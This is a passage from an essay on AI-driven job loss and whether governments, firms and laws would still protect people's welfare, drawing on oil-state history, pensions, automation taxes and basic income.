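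If Paglayan is right, states could have reason to keep schools open even when nobody needs the pupils' labor, because rulers might worry more about rebellion if millions were out of work. But a school designed to prevent rebellion doesn't have to teach useful skills or improve people's lives, and a government might find AI surveillance or propaganda a cheaper way to get obedience.

### Voting rights and the threat of revolution

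Fear of the masses could also lead rulers to share power. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that nineteenth-century elites gave more people the vote to prevent unrest and revolution. A promise of higher benefits would not have been believable, because elites could break it once the danger had passed, while the vote gave people a way to make the benefits continue.

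Suppose people can threaten a revolution in only one year out of five, and winning one would be worth 30 to them. The elite offers them benefits worth 10 a year. People expect the benefits to stop after the first year, once the threat has passed, so the offer is worth only 10 to them and they revolt. If they get the vote, they can keep the benefits for all five years, which is worth 50, so they accept.

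The elite will agree to grant the vote only if using force would cost it more. For example, if putting down the revolution would cost 60, the elite is better off granting the vote and paying 50. If AI police and autonomous weapons reduced the cost of force to 20, it would choose force.

Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found some support for this theory in the lead-up to Britain's Reform Act of 1832. Places closer to the farm laborers' riots of 1830–31 were more likely to elect politicians who favored reform. People don't need jobs to riot, so they could still threaten a government after losing their economic value, but they would lose the power to strike and would face a better-equipped state. The theory is about how people get the vote, and taking it away once they have it may be harder.

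### States that live on AI profits

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI could weaken several of these pressures at once, because states rely on citizens to pay taxes and carry out orders. The effect on taxes is easier to calculate. Suppose a health program costs $100 a year per person and raises each person's earnings by $500. At a 30 percent tax rate, the government collects an extra $150 per person, more than the program costs. If AI cuts wages to a fifth of their former level, the same health improvement raises earnings by only $100 and revenue by $30.

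The government in this example may be much richer than before because it can tax AI profits. It can afford the program more easily, but it now loses $70 a year per person by running it, so higher revenue alone doesn't determine whether it will fund the program.

Soldiers, police and officials also limit a government, because they can refuse its orders. Even a dictator who treats the population too badly risks losing the loyalty of those who police it, since they have families and neighbors. AI systems that did this work would have no such ties, and *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that this may appeal to governments, because the systems don't take bribes or build power bases of their own.

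Paying everyone an income from AI profits would help people who lost their wages. But a government funded by income taxes needs its people to work and cooperate, and it would need little from them if its money came from AI profits instead. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore warns that redistribution can solve an economic problem by making people rely more on the state just as the state has less reason to serve them.

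Drago and Laine call this loss of motive the *intelligence curse*, after the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to have worse governments and poorer people than expected. They compare states funded by AI with *rentier states*, which live largely on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing their citizens' work. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Drago and Laine suggest watching for a shift toward a revenue mix like Saudi Arabia's, where oil supplies about 75 percent.

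Some writers expect AI to weaken states' reasons to invest in their people more than oil wealth does. Oil runs out, so states that depend on it have some reason to prepare their people for other work, and they still need people to staff the army and the ministries. AI may keep improving, and it could do those army and ministry jobs too.

The comparison with oil states works less well in other respects. Oil deposits can't move, but an AI company can threaten to take its profits to a country with lower taxes. Many countries have no major AI company, so they could lose tax revenue from wages without gaining any AI profits to tax instead. That would leave them worse off than an oil state.

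### What oil money has done

Drago and Laine's first example of the resource curse is the Democratic Republic of Congo, where nearly three-quarters of people live on less than $2.15 a day despite an estimated $24 trillion worth of minerals in the ground. This is weak evidence about governments' motives, because unmined minerals bring in no revenue, and the World Bank, in the passage Drago and Laine quote, attributes the country's poverty to conflict, instability and authoritarian rule. Countries that have collected large sums from their resources are a better test.

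Researchers disagree about whether oil money harms democracy. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries, using data from 1971 to 1997, and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such countries might have been undemocratic for other reasons. They followed individual countries over time, using data from as far back as 1800, and found that rising resource income did not generally make a country less democratic.

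Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that looking at the long period as a whole obscures a change. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. After governments took control of the industry, oil did seem to help autocrats stay in power. If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect depends on who collects the money. AI companies are mostly private, so a government would come to resemble an oil state only if it taxed them heavily or owned them.

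The evidence on spending is also mixed. Lara Cockx and Nathalie Francken studied about 140 countries from 1995 to 2009 and found that those more dependent on natural resources spent a smaller share of national income on public education, with a similar pattern for public health. But Jean-Philippe Stijns found in 2006 that countries with more resource wealth per person tended to have more education.

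Both findings can be true. Suppose a country with a national income of 100 spends 5 on schools. It discovers oil, its income doubles to 200, and it raises school spending to 8. Spending has fallen from 5 to 4 percent of income, but the schools have 60 percent more money. A falling share may show that the government spends less on schooling than it can now afford, but it doesn't show that children are worse off than before.

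More spending doesn't guarantee better services, either. Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels (2013) studied Brazilian towns that received payments from offshore oil, which otherwise had little effect on the local economy. The towns reported spending more on public services, but residents saw much less improvement than those reports implied, and in some respects none.

### Generous and neglectful oil states

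*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares two autocracies that each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, which was still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa. Part of this gap arose because Oman has exported oil since the 1960s, while Equatorial Guinea became a large producer only in the 1990s. But after some 15 years of oil wealth, most people in Equatorial Guinea were still very poor, and the president's small circle controlled the money.

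Eibl and Hertog think Equatorial Guinea's government did what rulers of oil states will usually do if nothing stops them. Oman's rulers, by contrast, faced an armed rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar in the 1960s and 1970s. Sultan Qaboos, who deposed his father in 1970, fought the rebels and also built clinics and schools. Eibl and Hertog's statistical comparisons of oil-rich and oil-poor countries also support the view that threats to a regime can push it to spend on welfare.

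Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI. A ruler who provides welfare out of fear can stop when the fear passes, and AI could help the government find its opponents before they become dangerous. This objection is serious, but it is a prediction about technology that the history of oil states cannot confirm.

The wealthy Gulf monarchies are even harder to reconcile with the idea that states look after the people whose work they need. In Qatar, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, and they do most of the work outside government. The economy could not run without them, yet they receive far fewer benefits than citizens and can rarely stay permanently. Qatari citizens, most of whom work for the state, get free schooling, free health care and generous subsidies. They receive these benefits because they are citizens, even though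 the country depends much more on foreigners' labor.

Citizens of these countries have little power to defend their benefits, however. Several Gulf governments have cut subsidies and introduced taxes to reduce their deficits. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) found in experiments that Qataris had clear priorities among subsidies and kinds of public spending, but they can't vote out a government that ignores those priorities.

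Norway has put its oil income into a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and its public services are among the best in the world. It was a stable democracy with capable, honest officials long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those with strong democracies did not. Botswana shows that a country doesn't have to start out rich to stay democratic and provide public services as its resource wealth grows. It was very poor when it became independent in 1966, but it held regular elections as its diamond industry grew, and in 2002 it began offering HIV treatment through a national program.

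Norway is still an imperfect guide to a world without work. Oil supplies only about 30 percent of its government's revenue, so the state has a strong reason to want healthy and well-educated taxpayers. Norway shows that a democracy can share a windfall widely while it still needs its people to work and pay taxes.

Even governments funded mainly by oil have depended on some workers. In late 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut the country's production from nearly 6 million barrels a day to less than 2 million, which helped bring down the shah a few months later. A government that drew its income from fully automated data centers would have no workers who could cut that income by striking.

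## Protections that do not depend on being useful at work

The argument about AI and workers' welfare assumes that nothing else protects people as well as their employers' interest did. Retirees in rich countries are the strongest evidence against that assumption. Employers have little use for most of them, yet people over 65 had 87 percent of the average income across OECD countries in 2022, according to the OECD's *Incomes of older people*. Pensions and other public transfers supplied 56 percent of their income, work 27 percent, and capital about 10 percent. Some of the income from work may have been earned by younger relatives in the same household.

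These transfers are expensive. The OECD's *Old-age pensions* puts spending on old age and survivors at 9.4 percent of GDP in 2023, about a fifth of government spending. In the European Union, all social benefits, including health care, disability and family benefits, came to 27.3 percent of GDP in 2024, according to Eurostat figures reported by EUbusiness.

People over 75 had 80 percent of the average income, even though most of them will never work again and so nobody supports them as an investment. Children also live on other people's income, but they are a weaker test of whether support depends on being useful at work, because a government that pays for a child's schooling can expect the child to pay taxes later.

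### What keeps the transfers coming

In *Gerontocracy, Retirement, and Social Security*, Casey Mulligan and Xavier Sala-i-Martin argue that old people do well in politics partly because their labor is worth less. Political pressure takes time, and someone who could earn $30 an hour gives up $30 for each hour spent campaigning, while a retiree gives up much less. Old people may also benefit because nearly everyone expects to be old one day, whereas few people expect to change their race or even their occupation.

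If this is right, people who lose their economic value need not become politically weak. Those who lost their jobs to AI would have plenty of time to campaign, and workers who expected to be next would have reason to support them. But retirees compete for public money mostly with people who are busy working, whereas displaced workers would face the owners of AI, who could pay for lobbying, or have AI do it, without giving up any of their own time.

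It is also unclear how much old people's votes matter. *Aging and the politics of the welfare state* finds that an older median voter was not associated with significantly more generous pensions in 30 OECD countries from 1980 to 2010. Support from the rest of the population may matter more. In an OECD survey, 72 percent of respondents wanted their government to do more for their economic and social security, and 5 percent wanted it to do less.

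The transfers are most vulnerable in their funding. Most public pensions are *pay-as-you-go*, so today's workers pay for today's pensions. By 2050, almost all OECD countries will probably have at least 40 people over 65 for every 100 aged 20 to 64. Suppose that 100 workers earn a total of $6 million a year, owners of capital receive another $4 million, and 40 retirees get $30,000 each. The pensions cost $1.2 million, which is 20 percent of wages and 12 percent of all income. Now suppose AI doubles total income to $20 million but halves wages to $3 million. The same pensions take 40 percent of wages but only 6 percent of all income. The country can afford the pensions more easily than before, as long as it stops relying on wages to fund them.

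Governments already reduce pensions when they expect too few workers to fund them. Denmark will raise its retirement age to 70 from 2040, and Slovenia is gradually tying pensions more to prices than to wages. Retirees may not need to be useful at work to receive a pension, but so far their pensions have depended on other people's work.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2025) examine how governments could raise money without taxing wages. They find that consumption taxes could raise much of the revenue at first. If autonomous AI systems later absorb a growing share of resources, human consumption will also become too small a tax base, and governments may have to tax the systems themselves. They treat this as a harvesting problem, in which taking more from the AI systems today leaves them less to grow with, so the best tax rate depends on how much people care about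 the future.

There may be time to make the change. *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, describes a model in which labor's share of income would have to fall from 57 to 52 percent in a single year before tax revenue dropped.

### Owning the machines

People who own enough shares, land or pension savings could live on the profits from AI. In Barnett's argument about falling wages, for example, landowners become rich. But most people own very little. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares inequality in the United States using the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

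Much like Restrepo, Growiec and colleagues expect nearly all income to go eventually to the owners of compute and robots. They conclude that lasting reductions in inequality would require spreading this income widely. One way is *universal basic capital*, which gives everyone a stake in the capital. Another is a *universal basic income*, a regular payment to everyone, provided it is funded by taxes on capital and rises with capital income.

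If capital income grows, it matters a great deal whether the government pays people a share of that income or a fixed amount. Suppose 100 people earn 1 each in wages, and ten of them own all the capital, which brings in 900. The owners then have 91 each and everyone else has 1. If the government shares out a fifth of the capital income equally, each person gets 1.8, so those without capital have 2.8. If capital income then grows tenfold, the payment rises to 18, while a basic income fixed at 1.8 would not rise.

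In this example, taxing a fifth of the profits has the same effect as giving people a fifth of the shares. In practice, people who own shares don't have to rely on politicians to approve a payment every year, but those who are short of money might sell. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also make the shares useless in an emergency. People would still need political power under either arrangement, since a government can tax dividends away or seize the shares.

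Many countries would also have little to share out. Growiec and colleagues point out that if foreigners own the AI, its profits leave the country and people there receive nothing, just as they would if an autonomous AI kept the profits.

### Firms still need customers

Firms' need for customers with money to spend does little to stop competing firms from replacing workers, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) explain in *The AI Layoff Trap*. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings in wages but shares the loss of that worker's spending with every other firm in the industry.

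Suppose a task costs $100 when a worker does it and $30 when AI does, so automating it saves $70. The displaced worker then spends $35 less on the industry's products. If the industry has ten firms, the firm that automated the task bears only $3.50 of that loss. Suppose also that the cost of fitting AI into each further task rises by $1 for every percent of tasks already automated. Each firm will then automate 66.5 percent of its tasks, the point where this cost equals the $70 saving minus the $3.50 loss. If the firms could act together, they would count the full $35 loss and stop at 35 percent.

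| Firms in the industry | Tasks automated | Rise in profit per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $6.13 |
| 2 | 52.5% | $4.59 |
| 10 | 66.5% | $1.16 |
| Very many | 70% | $0 |

When an industry has very many firms, it automates twice as much as would be best for the firms' owners and makes no more profit than it did before AI. Every firm can foresee this, but each still does best by automating, whatever the others do.

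The model is more convincing about how firms behave than about how much harm they do. It holds output fixed, so lower spending means lower prices, but its measure of welfare includes only wages and profits, not what buyers save. In the basic version, owners spend nothing on the industry's products. If they did, firms could replace some of their lost customers with richer ones.

Firms' need for customers protects people only while they have money and nobody else has much more. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, so the American economy mostly produces what people want and can pay for. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that AI systems could come to control a growing share of spending, and that firms would then produce more for them. In a mild version of this future, people would live well but have less say in what the economy makes. In a severe one, AI systems would outbid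 people for land, energy and raw materials, and an income that once paid for food and housing would no longer be enough.

### Demand for human service

Some customers may keep paying for human service even when a machine would do. Restrepo disagrees with Korinek and Suh about whether this preference could keep wages growing, but even a small preference could support a lot of work in a rich economy. Suppose workers receive 60 percent of national income today, and AI makes the economy ten times as large while taking over all work except human service. Total wages would match today's if people spent 6 percent of national income on that service. If the economy grew a hundredfold, 0.6 percent would be enough.

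This arithmetic depends on the preference surviving as machines get better, and on buyers spreading their money across many workers. If they all want the same few singers and athletes, total wages could hold steady while most people find no work.

There is little evidence on how large the demand would be. Americans spend several times more on restaurant meals than on computers, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), but this doesn't show what diners would pay to keep human cooks and waiters, since restaurants employ them largely because machines can't yet do the work cheaply. People still keep horses for pleasure, but far fewer than they once kept for work, as *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* points out.

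### Votes and legal minimums

Laws can guarantee people a minimum level of welfare whatever employers want, and a high enough minimum limits the damage that the pursuit of profit can do. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 banned factory work by children under nine, limited the hours of older children and made them attend school. These children needed protection because factory owners found their labour useful. The Act also came late. *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, by the economist Betsey Stevenson, describes how output per person rose between 1760 and 1840 while workers' real wages barely grew, so many people worked their whole lives without sharing in the gains.

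Some legal protections, such as minimum wages and workplace safety rules, help only people who have jobs, and they can give employers another reason to choose machines. Others, such as a right to medical care or a pension, continue after a person loses their job. If AI replaces many workers, the protections tied to jobs will cover fewer and fewer people, even if no government repeals them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people who become economically weak will also find it harder to keep protections that do not depend on their work. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence governments and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Elections might continue while officials rely on AI to write and interpret laws that have become too complicated for citizens to follow. Elections so far cannot test this argument because most voters still live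 on wages or on transfers partly funded by other people's wages.

Work may also support democracy through what people learn from it. *The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026) models voters who judge policies with the knowledge they use in their jobs. A customs specialist at a port can judge a new inspection rule, but judging a plan to expand the port requires understanding how inspections, ships and trains fit together, as the people who coordinate the work do. In the model, politicians put more effort into good policies when more voters can recognize them. Employers pay workers for knowledge that helps production, but nobody pays them for what that knowledge adds to elections, because one vote almost never changes the result.

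In this model, the effect of AI depends on which jobs it takes. Suppose that 80 of every 100 hours of work are specialized and 20 are coordination. Specialists' understanding of complex policies is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and coordinators' is 0.8, so the average is 0.48. AI then takes over 20 hours of work, and the people who did it move into the remaining jobs. Average understanding rises to 0.50 if AI takes specialized work, but falls to 0.40 if it takes the coordination. Output per hour of human work rises by a quarter in both cases. A firm would automate coordination if that saved it slightly more, even though the country would be governed worse as a result.

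Bonomi also shows why equal votes might not bring equal protection. Voters who understand policy better respond more to what politicians offer them, so politicians direct more spending to them. If one group's understanding is 0.8 and another's is 0.4, the first gets twice as much targetable spending per person.

The evidence linking work to political knowledge is suggestive. In a Dutch survey, workers answered questions about family policy more accurately when the questions were closer to what they knew from their jobs. In a European survey, people with supervisory or strategic duties knew more about inflation and the central bank. Bonomi notes that neither result shows that the jobs caused the knowledge, and neither tests how that knowledge affects elections. The model assumes that everyone whom AI displaces finds another job. People who stopped working would lose this source of knowledge,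 but they would have more time to learn in other ways, and Bonomi thinks a broad education could give citizens much of the knowledge that narrow jobs don't.

### Generosity

People also help others when they have nothing to gain. Competition limits how much a firm can give away, as Owen's fellow factory owners knew, but a company with enormous profits and few rivals can give away more.

OpenAI once capped the profits its investors could receive and said that anything above the cap would benefit humanity, but the cap no longer exists. *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* adds that even under such a scheme, someone would have to decide who counts as humanity and how much each person gets. A *windfall clause*, which Korinek and Lockwood also assess, is a similar commitment by a company to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. Such a promise is easy to make early on, when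 the profits may never come. It is worth most if the company can't get out of it, as with the death benefits that gave a South African coal company a reason to provide its workers with medical treatment.

Developers could also try to build AI systems that care about people. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this would not be enough on its own, because every AI system could do what its users ask while the economy as a whole gradually stopped serving human interests. For example, an AI system that helps a company cut costs will also help it cut jobs.

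### Making people needed again, or paying them anyway

Governments can try to restore employers' reasons to need people, or they can support people whether or not anyone needs them. The earlier model of an employer who feeds its workers allows a rough comparison. Suppose a machine does a task for $3 and people with no other income cost at least $4 a task, so they aren't worth hiring. A tax of $1.50 on each machine task would raise the machine's price to $4.50. The employer would then hire people again at about $9 a day and have a reason to keep them well fed. But the economy would use about $4 worth of food for each task that a machine could have done for $3.

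The government could instead give everyone $4 a day to cover their basic physical needs. They would then be worth hiring even without the tax, like people who live off their own land, though for only $2.25 a day.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favor a tax on automation. In their example with ten firms, a tax of $31.50 on each automated task would make every firm stop automating at 35 percent, because each would then bear the whole loss of spending it causes. They suggest spending the revenue on retraining. If displaced workers then recovered more of their income, the tax could fall over time. A basic income would raise living standards but leave each firm's reason to automate unchanged.

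ITIF objects that taxes on automation, compute or AI use make a productive technology more expensive and weaken a country's competitiveness. It would rather governments reform taxes on profits, capital gains and consumption. The objection is serious for a country acting alone, since firms could move their work abroad. It is weaker if firms are automating so much that they reduce their own industry's profits.

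In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) propose distinguishing AI services that people consume from AI that firms use in production. Taxing only the consumer services would raise money without making production more expensive, but for the same reason it would do nothing to keep workers employed.

The best policy may also change as AI improves. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, find that a government should at first subsidize AI, because it narrows the pay gap between office workers and manual workers. Once AI has lowered office pay so much that office workers consider switching to manual jobs, the government should tax AI and subsidize manual work. Adding a basic income doesn't change this advice. But the advice depends on AI competing more with office work than with manual work, and better robots could change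 that.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) proposes taxing the workers whom AI makes more productive to compensate those it replaces. The tax starts at zero and rises as AI spreads and the gap between the two groups widens. If AI replaced all workers, there would be no workers left to tax.

AI that complements workers would need no tax. AI Frontiers argues that workers should hope for AI that is far better than people at the jobs it takes, provided that it leaves other essential jobs to people. American farms sell corn for about 10 cents a pound, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4. Machines have made harvesting so cheap that most of the price of the chips pays for transport, processing and retail, where people still do much of the work. A machine only slightly cheaper than a farmhand would have replaced the farmhand without making food much cheaper. But this protection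 lasts only until AI can also do the remaining jobs, and AI Frontiers accepts that who gets the income would then have to be a political decision.

Basic income and dividends from compute would still work even if people were no longer useful at work, but they are expensive. A basic income worth a quarter of the average income costs about a quarter of national income, nearly as much as EU countries now spend on all social benefits, though recipients would return some of it in taxes. Both policies also make people rely on a government that may need little from them, as in the oil states. Taxes that favor labor avoid this dependence for as long as they keep people in work, but those taxes have to rise as machines get cheaper.

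### Purpose without paid work

Even a generous income might not replace everything people get from a job, but Stevenson reports that richer people and richer countries are more satisfied with life, and that a given percentage rise in income brings the same gain in satisfaction at any income level. An extra $1,000 therefore does far more for a poor person than for a rich one, which is a good argument for sharing the profits from AI.

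Purpose is different because more money apparently does little to raise or lower it. In a survey of 132 countries, people in poorer ones were more likely to say their lives had an important purpose or meaning, but Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that this difference disappeared once they accounted for religion. In Japan, people with higher incomes report slightly more *ikigai*, the sense that life is worth living, but *ikigai* is much more closely linked to volunteering and community life.

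Stevenson cites research finding that lower-income workers feel a greater sense of purpose after they retire, which gives some reason for hope. But retirees have finished a career and usually have friends who have done the same, so their position is very different from that of a 25-year-old who has never been able to find a job.

Housework is a less encouraging precedent. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners removed much of the hard labor from American homes, but standards of cleanliness rose, and in 1965 mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework. Many felt that the work had become pointless, a feeling Betty Friedan called "the problem that has no name" in 1963. Many of them escaped it by taking a paid job, an option that AI might remove.

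Stevenson wants societies to give more recognition to parents, carers, neighbors, coaches and volunteers, whose roles don't depend on an employer. But she warns that many men who lost steady work also withdrew from these roles. People with more free time might not spend it together, either. Americans spent an average of 60 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 20 minutes in 2020, and most of that decline came before the pandemic.
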